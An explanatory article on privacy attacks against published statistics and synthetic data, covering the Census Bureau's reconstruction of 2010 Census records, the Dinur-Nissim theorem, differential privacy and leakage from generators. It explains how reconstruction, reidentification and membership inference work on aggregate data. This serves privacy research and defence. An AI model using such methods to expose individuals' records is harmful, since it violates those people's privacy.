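# The US Census reconstruction attack and whether synthetic records from generative models leak their training data

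## Tables, synthetic records and what counts as a leak

Statistical agencies, hospitals and companies hold tables in which each row describes one person. To share what a table contains without exposing those people, some publish only counts and averages, and others publish artificial rows that a computer model generates to imitate the real ones. Researchers at the US Census Bureau reconstructed individual records from the Bureau's own published tables, showing that published counts protect people less well than agencies had long assumed. Their result raises the question of whether an attacker could also recover people's records from artificial ones.

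In *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*, Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023) attacked tables from the 2010 Census. They could show from public data alone that their reconstructed records for 97 million people exactly matched the records behind the tables. The attack led the Bureau to protect the 2020 Census by adding random noise under a rule called differential privacy. Wang (2026) reported in *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* that a June 2026 order now bans such noise.

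### What the Census Bureau publishes

Microdata are data with one row per person or household. In the 2010 Census, a person's row held their block, sex, age, race and ethnicity, among other things. A published table holds counts of such rows, for example how many men aged 26 in California gave their race as White alone. The most geographically detailed tables cover census blocks, the smallest areas on the Bureau's map. The country had 11,078,297 blocks in 2010, of which 6,207,027 had residents, from one person to more than a thousand per block. On a block with one resident, a table of sex by age gives that resident's sex and age without their name.

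The Bureau counted 308,745,538 people in 2010 and published more than 150 billion statistics about them, or nearly 500 per person, though many of the statistics overlap. It applied much stricter rules to individual records than to tables. It released only a 10 percent sample of the records and identified no area with fewer than 100,000 people, while its tables went down to the single block. Before producing either, it exchanged the locations of selected households' records, a precaution called swapping. Abowd and colleagues write that statistical agencies had accepted the looser treatment of tables for half a century. Agencies assumed that adding people together hides them, but this fails if someone can reconstruct the individual records from the tables.

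### How a generator produces records

A generator is a model or algorithm fitted to a private table to produce artificial rows. The real rows are its training records, and the artificial rows are synthetic records.

Suppose a program fits a simple generator to a county health survey with columns for block, sex, age band and diagnosis. It calculates the share of respondents on each block, the share of each sex and age band within each block, and the share of each diagnosis within every combination of block, sex and age band. These shares are the generator's parameters. To produce a row, the program draws a block at random according to the shares, then a sex and age band for that block, then a diagnosis for that combination. It can produce any number of rows this way.

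*Rethinking Anonymity Claims in Synthetic Data Generation* (Ganev and De Cristofaro, 2026) lists the methods now in use, from Bayesian networks, which are chains of conditional shares much like the one above, to neural networks such as diffusion models and transformers. Nobody can read a neural network's parameters as shares, because training adjusts them in small steps until the network's output resembles the table. But both kinds of model are fitted to a table and then sampled to produce synthetic records.

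Synthetic records can reveal a real person's data even when none of them copies a real row. The usual argument for safety is that no synthetic row comes from any particular real row, so no one can be identified. Ganev and De Cristofaro quote the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, which held that this makes an attack "virtually impossible". Zhao, Januszewicz and Jung (2026), in *Position*, found vendors presenting such files as "anonymous by construction". The toy generator is a counterexample. If only one woman over 80 on a certain block answered the survey, the share of such women with her diagnosis is 100 percent. That parameter describes her alone, and every synthetic row for a woman over 80 on that block will carry her diagnosis. If the program had calculated diagnosis shares for the whole county, her answer would have been one among hundreds. The risk therefore depends on how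 closely the parameters follow individual rows.

### What can happen to one person

Call the woman Ruth. She is invented: 83 years old, with Parkinson's disease, on a block with three younger neighbours.

Suppose first that the county publishes only counts. For Ruth's block, they show four residents, one resident over 80, one woman over 80, and one resident over 80 with Parkinson's. No table combines sex with diagnosis, but together the counts imply that the resident over 80 is a woman with Parkinson's. An attacker who works this out has reconstructed a row that the county never published, though the row has no name attached. Reconstruction means recovering rows of a private table, or their hidden values, from what its holder published about it.

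An attacker can get the name from voter rolls and commercial databases, which list people with their address, sex and age. An attacker who finds one woman over 80 at an address on that block can attach Ruth's name to the row. This is called reidentification. Address, sex and age are quasi-identifiers, attributes that an attacker can know from other sources. Reidentification works on published rows as well as reconstructed ones. *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (Dwork and Roth, 2014) recounts how matching voter registrations with medical records stripped of names identified the records of the governor of Massachusetts.

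If a synthetic file contains no row that is Ruth's, an attacker has no row to attach her name to, but can still train a predictor on the file, enter her block, sex and age, and get the most likely diagnosis. This is attribute inference. In *SoK*, Golob, Pentyala and De Cock (2026) treat it as the same thing as reconstruction, because a guess at every hidden column completes the row. The distinction still matters, because a guess can be right for reasons unrelated to the person's record.

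If the file shows that most people over 80 in the county have high blood pressure, the attacker will guess that Ruth has it and will probably be right. The guess would have been the same if Ruth had thrown the survey away. Dwork and Roth give the example of a smoker whose insurer reads a study linking smoking to cancer. His premiums may rise, and they grant that this may harm him, but they do not count it as a leak of his data because the study would have reached the same conclusion without him. This reasoning leads to the leave-one-out baseline, which is what an attacker could infer about a person if that person's row had not been used. Only success beyond that baseline counts against the release. When a generator causes the excess, this is usually called memorization, meaning that the generator has retained details of particular training records beyond the pattern of the population.

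Measuring the baseline exactly would require refitting the generator for every respondent, Ruth included, with that person's record left out. To save computation, Golob and colleagues instead run the same attack on people in the training table and on people from the same population who were left out of it, and take the difference in success as the sign of memorization.

Membership inference requires the attacker to know more than reconstruction does, and it reveals less. The attacker already has a person's details and wants to find out whether that person's row was among the training records. This may be harmless if the records came from a general health survey, but if they came from a Parkinson's clinic, it reveals the person's diagnosis. Plain averages can carry the same risk. Studies of inherited disease used to publish how common each DNA variant was among their patients, and someone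 with a person's genome could in theory use those frequencies to tell whether that person was a patient. Dwork and Roth report that the US National Institutes of Health and the Wellcome Trust responded by ending public access to the frequencies.

Verbatim copying is the easiest harm to look for but the hardest to interpret. A synthetic row identical to Ruth's is alarming because her combination of values is rare. A row identical to a healthy 45-year-old man's means little, because a generator trained without his record would produce one anyway. Zhao and colleagues argue that finding no copies should not reassure us, and that rare and atypical records bear most of the remaining risk.

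In an extreme example, Ganev and De Cristofaro took a training table of ten points and built a "synthetic" file from its three outliers, each shifted slightly, plus 70 copies of a single point in the middle. The file passed all three of the closeness tests that vendors commonly run. Two of those tests use the fifth percentile of the distances, and the three shifted outliers, about 4 percent of the 73 rows, fall below it.

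### Differential privacy

Differential privacy turns the comparison with and without Ruth into a mathematical condition on the procedure that produces the release. Let M be a randomized procedure, for instance one that fits a generator. Let D and D′ be two tables that differ only in that one of them lacks one person's row, and let S be any set of possible outputs. The procedure is differentially private if, for every such pair in either order and every S,

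Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The number ε (epsilon) is the privacy budget, and a smaller budget means stronger protection. The term δ (delta) allows for a small probability of failure, which must be much smaller than one divided by the number of rows. Otherwise, a procedure could meet the definition while publishing a few people's rows in full.

A survey technique older than differential privacy shows how randomness can protect respondents. The interviewer asks about something embarrassing, and each respondent flips a coin in private. If it lands tails, they answer truthfully. If it lands heads, they flip again and say yes for heads and no for tails. Someone with the trait says yes with probability 3/4 and someone without it with probability 1/4, so one person's true answer changes the chance of any reply by at most a factor of three, which corresponds to an ε of about 1.1. The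 interviewer can still estimate how common the trait is, because the coin flips have a known effect on the total.

With δ at zero, an ε of 1 allows a probability ratio of about 2.7, and an ε of 10 allows about 22,000. If an output would have had a 1 in 100,000 chance without Ruth's row, including her row can raise that chance to at most 2.7 in 100,000 when ε is 1, and to 22 percent when ε is 10. An attacker who starts out 50 percent sure that Ruth is in the table can become at most 73 percent sure when ε is 1, and 99.995 percent sure when ε is 10.

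Budgets are often large in practice. Ganev and De Cristofaro put many real deployments between 1 and 20. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a guide from Google researchers, treats values below 10 as reasonable and values below 1 as strong. At 10, the inequality by itself gives Ruth almost no protection. The argument for such a budget has to be that the guarantee covers even an attacker who knows every other row in the table, while real attackers know far less and may be far less successful than the bound allows. How successful they are has to be tested by experiment, and the answer can change as attacks improve.

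The guarantee also covers individual rows, and one person may have more than one. If Ruth answered the survey in two different years and both rows are in the table, her effective privacy budget is twice the stated one.

The most important consequence of the definition for synthetic records is that computing something from a differentially private output cannot weaken the guarantee, as long as the computation does not use the private table again. This property is called post-processing, and its proof is short. Let f be any function of the output, let S now be a set of possible results of f, and let T be the set of outputs that f sends into S. Then f(M(D)) is in S exactly when M(D) is in T, and the inequality already limits the probability that M(D) is in T. If f uses random numbers of its own, it is a random choice among fixed functions, so the same limit holds.

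Sampling is such a function, because each synthetic row is computed from the fitted parameters. If the fitting procedure is differentially private, ten rows or ten billion rows carry the same ε. The inequality still applies if one of them happens to match Ruth's, and if ε is small, the match would have been nearly as likely without her record in the training data.

The protection no longer holds once someone uses the real table again. Ganev and De Cristofaro point out that the vendors' closeness tests use it every time, because they measure each new file's distance to the training records, and that clients usually see the scores.

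### What the attacker can reach

Attackers differ in how much access they have to a generator, and Ruth's case shows why this matters. Suppose a company fitted the toy generator without differential privacy.

If the company publishes one fixed file, the attacker has only the rows in it. A woman over 80 on Ruth's block may appear once or not at all. According to Ganev and De Cristofaro, between about 2018 and 2022 providers usually produced a single dataset and discarded the model.

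Newer products let customers generate as many rows as they want, and often let them specify what kind. An attacker could then request a thousand rows for women over 80 on that block and see Parkinson's in all of them. An attacker who has the model's parameters can look up the 100 percent share directly, without generating any rows.

Anyone who holds a generative model's parameters can sample from it and so produce a file of synthetic records. An attack that succeeds on a fixed file is therefore also available to anyone with more access, but an auditor who finds no leak in one file has learned little about an interface that will produce a million rows. Ponomareva and colleagues recommend publishing only the file for this reason, since attacks that depend on querying the generator are impossible once the provider has erased it or locked it away.

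Researchers don't agree on the terms for an attacker's access to a generator. Ganev and De Cristofaro use no-box for a fixed file, black-box for sampling on demand and white-box for access to the parameters, while Golob and colleagues call their attacks on a fixed file fully black-box. In the broad sense, black-box means that the attacker sees only the generator's output rows, not its parameters, whether the rows come in a single file or in unlimited supply. Two "black-box" results can therefore be based on very different numbers of rows.

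If the company had fitted the generator with differential privacy, the same ε would limit what all of these attackers could learn about Ruth, including the one who holds the parameters. Without differential privacy, each additional row an attacker draws can improve the estimate of what the generator has stored about her.

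## Theory: how accurate answers, and large samples, give records away

An attacker could work out Ruth's diagnosis from four counts because she was the only resident over 80 on her block. In *Revealing information while preserving privacy*, Dinur and Nissim (2003) proved that if a data holder answers enough counts about a table accurately enough, an attacker can recover almost all of a hidden column, even when no one in the table is unusual. Their theorem began the research that led to differential privacy.

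### The theorem

An attacker knows the identifying attributes of all n people in a table but doesn't know one particular yes-or-no attribute, such as whether each person has diabetes. This secret bit is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The attacker obtains counts of how many people in various subsets have a 1, and each count may be wrong by up to E.

*What is Aggregate?* (2021), a draft textbook chapter that extends course material by Jonathan Ullman and Adam Smith, gives a version with explicit constants. The attacker gets answers for 20n random subsets, each formed by flipping a coin for every person. If no answer is off by more than E, then with very high probability the attacker can produce a list of n bits, one per person, that is wrong for at most 256E² people.

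That guarantee is strong only when E is well below the square root of n, which is 1,000 for a million people. If every answer is within 10 of the truth, the attacker guesses wrong for at most 25,600 of the million people, or 2.6 percent. Coin flips would be wrong for half of them. A more careful proof would improve the constants substantially.

A case with four people, A, B, C and D, shows how counts pin down bits and how errors loosen them. Suppose the published counts are

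A + B = 1
B + C = 2
A + C + D = 1

The count for B and C means that both must be 1. Then A and D must both be 0. Only one of the sixteen possible assignments fits. Without the count for A, C and D, two assignments would fit, but the attacker would still be certain about A, B and C.

If each count can be off by 1 in either direction, the count for A and B no longer rules out anything, because two bits always add up to 0, 1 or 2. The count for B and C rules out only the four assignments in which both are 0, and the count for A, C and D rules out only the two in which all three are 1. Ten assignments remain, and each person has a 1 in some of them and a 0 in others.

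### Why the attack works

In a large table, an attacker can overcome this kind of error by using counts over random subsets. The attacker looks for a list of bits whose counts on those subsets are all within E of the published answers. The true list fits, so at least one such list exists. The attack could fail if another list also fits but is wrong about many people.

Suppose a candidate list is wrong about w people. A random subset includes about half of them. Each included person wrongly marked 1 pushes the candidate's count above the true count, and each wrongly marked 0 pushes it below. The gap between the two counts has a standard deviation of half the square root of w, which is 8E if w is 256E². A gap above 2E eliminates the candidate, since the published answer cannot be within E of both counts. By the chapter's estimate, the gap for each random subset exceeds 4E with probability at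 least 1/10.

The chance that any given bad candidate survives all 20n subsets is then at most 0.9 to the power 20n, which is less than 1 in 2^(2n). There are only 2^n candidates, so the chance that at least one bad candidate survives is below 1 in 2^n.

Checking all 2^n lists is infeasible even for a hundred people. Dinur and Nissim's attacker instead uses linear programming, a standard method for optimizing under linear constraints. The program lets each bit be any fraction between 0 and 1 and finds the fractions that minimize the largest disagreement with the published answers. The attacker then rounds each fraction to 0 or 1. This takes time polynomial in n, and linear programs are fast to solve in practice.

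The proof carries over with one extra step. If a bit is wrong after rounding, the fraction was at least one half away from the truth, so a solution with many wrong bits still produces large gaps on random subsets. There are infinitely many fractional solutions, so the candidates can't be counted directly, but moving every fraction to the nearest multiple of 1/n changes each count by at most one half and leaves finitely many candidates. This crude argument needs somewhat more subsets, on the order of n log n. The chapter uses 20n subsets, with a slightly weaker bound on the errors. The Census Bureau's attack used a related program that allows only whole numbers.

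Corrupting a few of the answers does not stop the attack. In *The Price of Privacy and the Limits of LP Decoding*, Dwork, McSherry and Talwar found that when the answers are random weighted sums of the secret values, linear programming still succeeds with just under 23.9 percent of them arbitrarily wrong, provided the others are accurate.

Errors of about the square root of n are close to the largest that an attacker with 20n counts can overcome. The chapter shows this with a data holder who draws a fifth of the rows at random, computes every count from them and multiplies by five. The answers are off by roughly the square root of n log n, only slightly more than the theorem allows. Yet an attacker can only guess the bits of the people who were not drawn, and so will get about 40 percent of the column wrong. The data holder could publish the drawn rows and still defeat reconstruction by this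 measure, although a fifth of the people would have their real records in public. A failed reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that a release is private.

### A generator as a source of counts

An attacker who holds a synthetic file can estimate any count. To learn how many of the n training records have some property, the attacker takes the share of synthetic rows that have it and multiplies by n. If the generator's own distribution had exactly the same share p as the training table, the only error would come from sampling. With m synthetic rows, its standard error is

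n × √(p(1 − p)/m)

For a table of 10,000 training records, this gives:

| Synthetic rows (m) | Standard error for a property that 5,000 people share | Standard error for a property that one person has |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 50 | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 5 | 0.1 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.5 | 0.01 |

The theorem starts to matter when errors fall below about 100, the square root of 10,000, and a million rows bring the sampling error for a large group far below that. The estimate for a single person is even more precise. A combination that only Ruth has in the training table would appear about once in 10,000 rows, with a 37 percent chance of not appearing at all. In a million rows it would appear about 100 times, which is enough to tell whether one training record has it or two.

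Sampling more rows does not reduce the model's own error, which is the difference between the generator's share and the training table's share. The toy generator from the previous section has no such error, because its shares for block, sex, age band and diagnosis match the training table exactly. Anyone who samples enough rows from it can therefore recover the whole table.

At the other extreme, a generator could learn the population's shares perfectly and nothing else about the 10,000 people in its training table. Those people are a random sample of the population, so if half the population has a property, the number in the table who have it will typically differ from 5,000 by about 50, the square root of 10,000 × 0.5 × 0.5. An estimate of that number from the generator's output would typically be off by about 50 even with a billion synthetic rows. With only 10,000 rows, sampling error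 in the output raises the typical error to about 71.

So an ideal model of the population makes errors on the order of the square root of n. *What is Aggregate?* says the threshold matters because errors of this size arise anyway when a table is a sample from a population. A researcher who only wants to learn about the population loses little by accepting them. Reconstruction becomes a threat when a generator matches its training table more closely than knowledge of the population would allow.

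Golob and colleagues found that raising ε above about 10 in differentially private generators hardly improved reconstruction. At that point the noise mattered little, and the main limit was the model's own error, which depended on how much of the table's structure each generator could represent.

An attacker can compute the count for every one of the 2^n subsets of people from a synthetic file, unlike from a list of published counts. The chapter has a simpler bound for that case: if every answer is within E of the truth, the attacker gets at most 4E people wrong. So any file that leaves the attacker wrong about 40 percent of people must be off by at least a tenth of n on some subset, which is 1,000 or more for 10,000 people. That error may not matter to a researcher, because the badly answered subsets can be ones nobody would study, such as the group of people whose bits the attacker guessed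 wrong.

### From subsets of people to groups of attributes

In the theorem, an attacker can ask about any subset of people. Synthetic rows don't correspond to particular people, so an attacker with a synthetic file can only ask about groups defined by attributes, such as women over 80 on a certain block.

In principle that may be enough. If every person in the table has a different combination of known attributes, a rule that randomly assigns each possible combination to "in" or "out" selects a random subset of the people. An attacker can apply the same rule to synthetic rows. But if two men of the same age live on one block and the attacker knows nothing else about them, every such rule selects both or neither, so the attacker can learn from counts only how many of the two have a 1.

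Accuracy is the larger obstacle. A random rule might include 83-year-old women on one block but exclude 84-year-old women on the same block, and so on across the table. A generator that smooths over neighbouring ages and blocks will give roughly the population's answer to such a count, with an error around the square root of n. To do better, it must have kept detail about individual combinations of attributes. *What is Aggregate?* notes that the attack does not need perfectly random subsets, and that researchers have proved versions of it for some ordinary tables of counts. However, some families of counts lack the necessary property and are much easier to protect. Experiments are needed to show whether the counts that real generators preserve are good enough for the attack, and later sections cover linear attacks of this kind.

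Large model error does not protect a particular person, either. A generator could miss most broad counts by 50 and still reproduce Ruth's row, because her record barely affects those counts. The theorem gives conditions under which almost everyone is exposed, but it does not guarantee that anyone is safe when those conditions fail.

### When a correct guess counts as reconstruction

Success is easy to judge in Dinur and Nissim's setting because the attacker starts with no information about the secret bits and can do no better than chance without the counts. In a real table, an attacker can often guess correctly from general knowledge, as with Ruth's blood pressure.

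Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *Data Reconstruction*, tried to define reconstruction in a way that allows for this. They address what should count as inverting a release, rather than which releases an attacker can invert, and leave open whether any single definition can cover every case.

Defining a successful attack as one that beats the best guess anyone could make without seeing the release can miss serious leaks, as Cohen and colleagues show. Suppose each image in a private collection is the Mona Lisa with probability one half and otherwise a photograph of a random citizen. Someone who always guesses "the Mona Lisa" is almost certain to name an image in the collection. No attacker can do noticeably better, so under this definition even recovering a citizen's private photograph doesn't count as a success.

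Their alternative is to compare each attacker with itself. The attacker sees the release, computed from the real dataset S, and names a reconstruction z. One then checks z against S, and also against a fresh dataset T drawn from the same source, which had no influence on the release. A procedure is safe in their sense if, for every attacker,

Pr[z matches S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[z matches T] + δ

They call this Narcissus resiliency, because the attacker competes with its own reflection. A guess of the Mona Lisa matches S and T equally well, so it doesn't count as a successful attack, while a particular citizen's photograph will match S and almost never T. In the county survey, "someone over 80 has high blood pressure" would match almost any fresh sample of respondents, but "a woman over 80 on this block has Parkinson's" would match few. With suitable choices of what counts as a match, the definition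 reduces to differential privacy or to protection against membership inference.

All this requires knowing how the release was produced and being able to draw fresh datasets, but an auditor often has only one release and one private dataset. For that case, Cohen and colleagues propose calling a record extractable if a short program can print it when given the release, while any program that prints it without the release must be much longer. A string's Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that prints it. No algorithm can compute this length for every string, so an auditor would run several compression programs and see whether any shrinks the record.

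This test suits a photograph or a long passage of text better than a row of a table. Ruth's block, sex, age band and diagnosis take up a few dozen bits, and almost any program that reads a file and prints one row from it is longer than that. The definition allows an auditor to test many rows at once, but for a single row with few columns, the comparison with fresh data is more useful.

### What sampling hides about the model

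The estimates above concern counts. Other researchers have tried to bound what the rows can reveal by any method, and in particular to determine whether an attacker who sees only the rows learns less than one who has the parameters.

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of a generator network and a second network that learns to tell the generator's output from real data. *On the Privacy Properties of GAN-generated Samples* (Lin, Sekar and Fanti, 2022) shows that an ordinary GAN, trained without added noise, has some differential privacy of its own, under assumptions about the networks and the success of training. For any fixed ε, δ grows in proportion to m/n, where n is the number of training records and m is the number of synthetic rows.

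That offers almost no protection. Publishing m real rows, picked at random from the n, would satisfy differential privacy at the same rate, with ε of zero and δ of m/n. Even a single synthetic row brings δ to about 1/n, which is already too large. Lin and colleagues conclude that a GAN also needs differentially private training.

Their result on membership inference looks better. They let the attacker draw unlimited rows and measure success by the AUC, the probability that the attack ranks a random training record above a random outsider. Pure guessing gives 0.5. How far the AUC can exceed 0.5 depends on how far the generator's distribution is from the population's. If the two differ by at most 0.1 in total variation, meaning that the probabilities they assign to any event differ by at most 0.1, the AUC cannot exceed 0.595. For GANs, the bound on the excess over 0.5 is inversely proportional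 to the fourth root of n, so halving it takes sixteen times as many training records.

This matches the calculation with counts, in which a generator that has learned only the population reveals nothing about its training table. But the result assumes a formula for how training picks the parameters, which Lin and colleagues think is unlikely to hold strictly in practice. An AUC is also an average over records, so a few people like Ruth could be fully exposed in a large table without raising it much.

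*Privacy Amplification Through Synthetic Data* (Pierquin, Bellet and colleagues, 2025) examines whether synthetic rows from a differentially private model are better protected than the model's parameters, an effect called privacy amplification. Post-processing already guarantees that the rows are at least as well protected. The paper works out the answer for linear regression with random noise added to the fitted parameters, where the model turns a seed of d input numbers into a synthetic row.

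Releasing synthetic records instead of the model's parameters may not improve privacy if the attacker chooses the seed. For any seed, there is a pair of tables, differing in one record, for which a single output leaks as much as the parameters would. An attacker could choose the seed through an interface that lets customers supply the inputs.

The privacy loss can be much smaller when the seed is random and stays hidden. Suppose a model outputs one number, the sum of d products, each a noisy parameter times a random input. For large d, the number's distribution is close to a bell curve centred on zero. One person's record shifts the parameters, but this only makes the curve slightly wider or narrower. For the bell curve, the privacy loss is about 1/(2d) of the loss from publishing the parameters, or one two-thousandth when d is 1,000. The loss rises in proportion to the total count of numbers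 released, across all rows and columns. Pierquin and colleagues did not prove these rates for the exact output, and their simulations with ten released numbers suggest that the loss falls more slowly, in proportion to one over the square root of d.

*Privacy Amplification Persists under Unlimited Synthetic Data Release* (Pierquin, Bellet and colleagues, 2026) showed that, for linear generators, these gains persist however many rows are released, though they had seemed to depend on releasing few. Even unlimited rows reveal only how the columns vary together. Many different sets of parameters produce exactly the same pattern, so the attacker can't tell which of them the data holder fitted.

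How much this helps depends on R, the size of the parameters relative to the noise. When one record has only a small effect on the parameters, the loss from unlimited rows is at most about

2R² / (2R² + d − 1)

of the loss from publishing them. With d at 10, that is 18 percent for an R of 1 and 96 percent for an R of 10. With no limit on R the advantage disappears in the worst case, so a data holder who wants to rely on it has to cap the size of the parameters during training.

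Neither paper gives much reason to think that generators trained without differential privacy are safe. As the noise shrinks, R grows without limit and the formula's value approaches 100 percent. The toy generator would not benefit even with noise, because its parameters are the shares that an attacker estimates from the rows, and no other set of shares produces the same output.

To see whether the effect extends beyond linear models, Pierquin and colleagues used differential privacy to train variational autoencoders, small neural networks that learn to compress records into a few numbers and rebuild them. They then attacked the synthetic rows, using 3,000 models of their own to learn what the output looks like with and without a target record. The attack's success rose with the number of rows and soon levelled off, at a lower level for models that compressed records into more numbers. The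 table allowed only eight possible records, so a modest number of rows was enough to estimate the generator's whole distribution. With realistic tables, success would probably level off only after far more rows.

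## The Census Bureau's attack on its own 2010 tables

The 2010 Census tables contain exact counts with no added noise, so the error E in Dinur and Nissim's theorem is zero. The Bureau's main protection was swapping households in the file behind the tables. Abowd and colleagues tried to rebuild that file from the published tables with ordinary optimization software. They all worked for the Bureau as employees or contractors at the time, so they could also compare the result with the confidential records, which no outside attacker could do. The *Harvard Data Science Review* accepted their study in 2025.

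### The file behind the tables

The Bureau turned the raw census forms, which carry names and addresses, into an edited file with one row for each of the 308,745,538 residents. It filled in missing answers and left out the names. It then swapped households to make a second file, from which it computed every published table.

Swapped households had to match in number of people and number of adults. Almost every household had some chance of being swapped, but the chance was higher for those on blocks with few residents and those with a member whose race was unique on the block. The Bureau replaced some values with synthetic ones for people in group quarters, such as dormitories and prisons.

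The Bureau told users in its documentation that, because of swapping, they should not assume that a one or a two in a table reveals anything about a particular person. For the individual records it released, the Bureau supplemented swapping by limiting the sample and the geographic detail, and by requiring any group identified in the records to have at least 10,000 people nationwide. The main set of tables had no minimum of any kind.

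The Bureau published its 150 billion statistics in 180 table sets. The attack used 18 sets that describe blocks and 16 that describe census tracts, which are groups of blocks averaging about 4,300 residents. Excluding counts that can be calculated from others, these 34 sets contain about 5 billion numbers for populated areas, or 16 per resident.

### How counts become rows

The attack reconstructs each person's block, sex, age, race and ethnicity. People could tick one or more of six race categories, which gives 63 combinations, and ethnicity is recorded as Hispanic or not. With two sexes and 103 age values, there are 25,956 possible combinations of these attributes for a person on a given block.

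A reconstruction assigns each kind of person on each block a whole number, which is zero for nearly all of them. Every published count then becomes a linear constraint. If a tract had three non-Hispanic White women aged 30, the numbers for that kind of person on all of the tract's blocks must add up to three. In matrix form, the attacker looks for a list x of whole numbers, none of them negative, such that

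Ax = c

where c is the list of published counts, and each row of A marks with ones and zeros which kinds of person one count includes.

A block has far fewer published counts than possible kinds of person, so many lists of residents could fit them. On small blocks, zeros in the tables rule out most of these lists. If a table shows that no resident of a block is Asian, alone or in combination with another race, that zero rules out 32 of the 63 race combinations for both sexes and every age. At least one list always fits, because the Bureau computed the tables from a real file.

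Abowd and colleagues used Gurobi, a commercial solver for integer programs, which are optimization problems whose unknowns must be whole numbers. Their program has a yes-or-no variable for each person who might exist. If the tables show 50 women aged 22 to 24 on a block, the program includes 50 variables for 22-year-old Hispanic Asian women there, since the block can't have more than 50 of them. The solver sets each variable to one or zero so that every constraint holds, and each variable set to one becomes a row. If several lists fit, the solver returns one of them arbitrarily. The researchers did not try to make it choose the most plausible one.

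They solved one program for each tract using both the block and tract tables. For comparison, they also solved one for each block using only the block tables. The tract tables supply single years of age, which the block tables lack for people over 21. The tract tables also link the blocks within a tract, because the blocks' rows must add up to the tract's counts.

### Why sex and age band are always right

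One block table gives the number of males and females in each of 23 age bands. Another gives counts by single year of age for people under 20. Together they divide residents into 38 age bands: single years through age 21, then bands of two to five years, and one band for everyone aged 85 or over.

For each block, the attacker therefore has the exact number of males and females in each age band, and can write out one row per resident before running any program. If the tables show two women aged 30 to 34, the attacker writes two rows for them. Every reconstruction that fits the tables has the same number of rows for each combination of block, sex and age band. The attacker still has to work out each resident's race and ethnicity, and the exact age of anyone over 21.

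Nine more block tables repeat the counts by sex and age for one racial or ethnic group at a time, and an attacker can use them to determine many residents' race and ethnicity directly. Suppose a block of 16 people has one non-Hispanic White man aged 67 to 69. The table for non-Hispanic White residents then shows a 1 for men of that age. If the table for all 16 residents also shows a 1, the block has only one man in that age band, and he must be non-Hispanic White. If it shows a 2, the other man is Hispanic or of another race, and someone who knows only the two men's ages and addresses can't tell which is which.

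The race tables can also leave an ambiguity, because the counts by sex and age put everyone who reported two or more races into one group. In an invented block of ten people, none of them Hispanic, a man of 35 and a woman of 72 each reported two races. The tables show that one resident is White and Black and another is White and Asian, but they don't connect either combination to a sex or an age, so two lists of residents fit. If the man were a boy of 12, only one list would fit, because separate tables give the race of adults, and only the woman's combination would appear there.

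### How much two reconstructions can differ

Muralidhar (2022), in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, objected that practically infinitely many reconstructions fit the tables and that each gives people different identities. If so, an arbitrarily chosen reconstruction would be weak evidence about anyone. Abowd and colleagues answered with a second integer program, which measures how different the possible reconstructions can be.

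The program starts from one reconstruction and searches for the list that differs from it as much as possible while still satisfying the constraints. Let h be the first list, with hᵢ people of kind i on a block of N residents, and let h′ be the second. The program finds the largest value of

100 × Σ |hᵢ − h′ᵢ| / 2N

The denominator includes a factor of 2 because changing one row lowers the count for one kind of person and raises it for another. In the invented block of ten people, swapping the races of the man and the woman changes four counts by one each, so the result is 100 × 4/20, or 20 percent, which means two of the ten rows are uncertain.

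This number depends on which reconstruction is used as the starting point. If that reconstruction lies in the middle of the possibilities, two others can be up to twice as far from each other as either is from it. Abowd and colleagues therefore doubled the result to cover any attacker using any software. Solution variability in this sense is the largest share of rows that can differ between two reconstructions that both fit the published tables.

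When only one list of records fits a block's published tables, that list must match the swapped file's rows for the block in every attribute except exact age within a band. An attacker can check whether only one list fits using just the published tables, and so can find out which blocks the reconstruction has right. In Dinur and Nissim's theorem, by contrast, the attacker is guaranteed to get most of the column right but cannot tell which entries are wrong.

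Solving the second program with all the tract constraints took too much computation to do for the whole country. The researchers simplified it by treating each block separately and requiring only that its rows not exceed the tract's counts. These looser constraints allow more lists, so the published figures overstate how much reconstructions that meet all the constraints can vary.

Solution variability was zero on 70 percent of populated blocks. These blocks were mostly small, and their 97 million residents made up 31 percent of the population.

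| Residents on the block | People (millions) | Blocks with zero variability | People unique on their block by sex and age band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–9 | 8.1 | 99.5% | 81.7% |
| 10–49 | 67.6 | 78.5% | 50.3% |
| 50–99 | 69.1 | 32.6% | 26.9% |
| 100–249 | 80.0 | 12.6% | 12.2% |
| 250–499 | 42.9 | 2.9% | 3.4% |
| 500–999 | 27.0 | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| 1,000 or more | 14.0 | 1.1% | 0.2% |

Nationwide, no reconstruction from these tables can differ from the swapped file in more than 20.1 percent of its rows. A row counts as different if even one attribute is wrong, so a row with the right ethnicity but the wrong race counts toward the 20.1 percent.

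The result depends on which tables the attacker uses. The researchers had earlier used 32 table sets, leaving out the two that count all 63 race combinations for everyone and for adults. With those 32, variability was zero on only 65 percent of blocks, which had 82.9 million residents. The two extra table sets made another 14.3 million rows certain. Adding a table can never increase the variability, because a list that fails one constraint still fails when the attacker adds another. The Bureau published 177 table sets at block level and 84 at tract level, so an attacker who used more of them could probably push the 97 million higher.

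### Checking the rows against the confidential files

Abowd and colleagues then compared their rows with the two confidential files, pairing each reconstructed row with at most one real row on the same block. They found that 95.2 percent of the rows matched the swapped file on block, sex, age band, race and ethnicity. The actual error was thus 4.8 percent, well below the ceiling of 20.1 percent. Only 48.5 percent matched when they used exact age instead of age band, because the solver had often put people a year or two away from their true age.

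The edited file is the better measure of harm because it holds people's own answers, without the swaps. The reconstruction matched 91.9 percent of the edited file's rows, again with age compared by band. The swapped file matched 96.4 percent of those rows, so no reconstruction of it could be expected to do better.

The separate effects of combining people into tables and altering individual records are clearest on blocks with fewer than ten residents. There the reconstruction matched 99.9 percent of the swapped file, so the tables had hidden almost nothing. Both the reconstruction and the swapped file matched only 74.0 percent of the edited file, because the Bureau's swaps and other changes to individual records had altered about a quarter of the rows. On blocks with 1,000 or more residents, these changes had altered fewer than 1 percent of the rows, but the solver made more mistakes because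 many lists of residents fit the tables.

### Attaching names

Reconstructed rows have no names, so Abowd and colleagues tested whether an attacker could add them. They used two files of people whose block, sex and age the attacker knows but whose race and ethnicity the attacker wants to learn.

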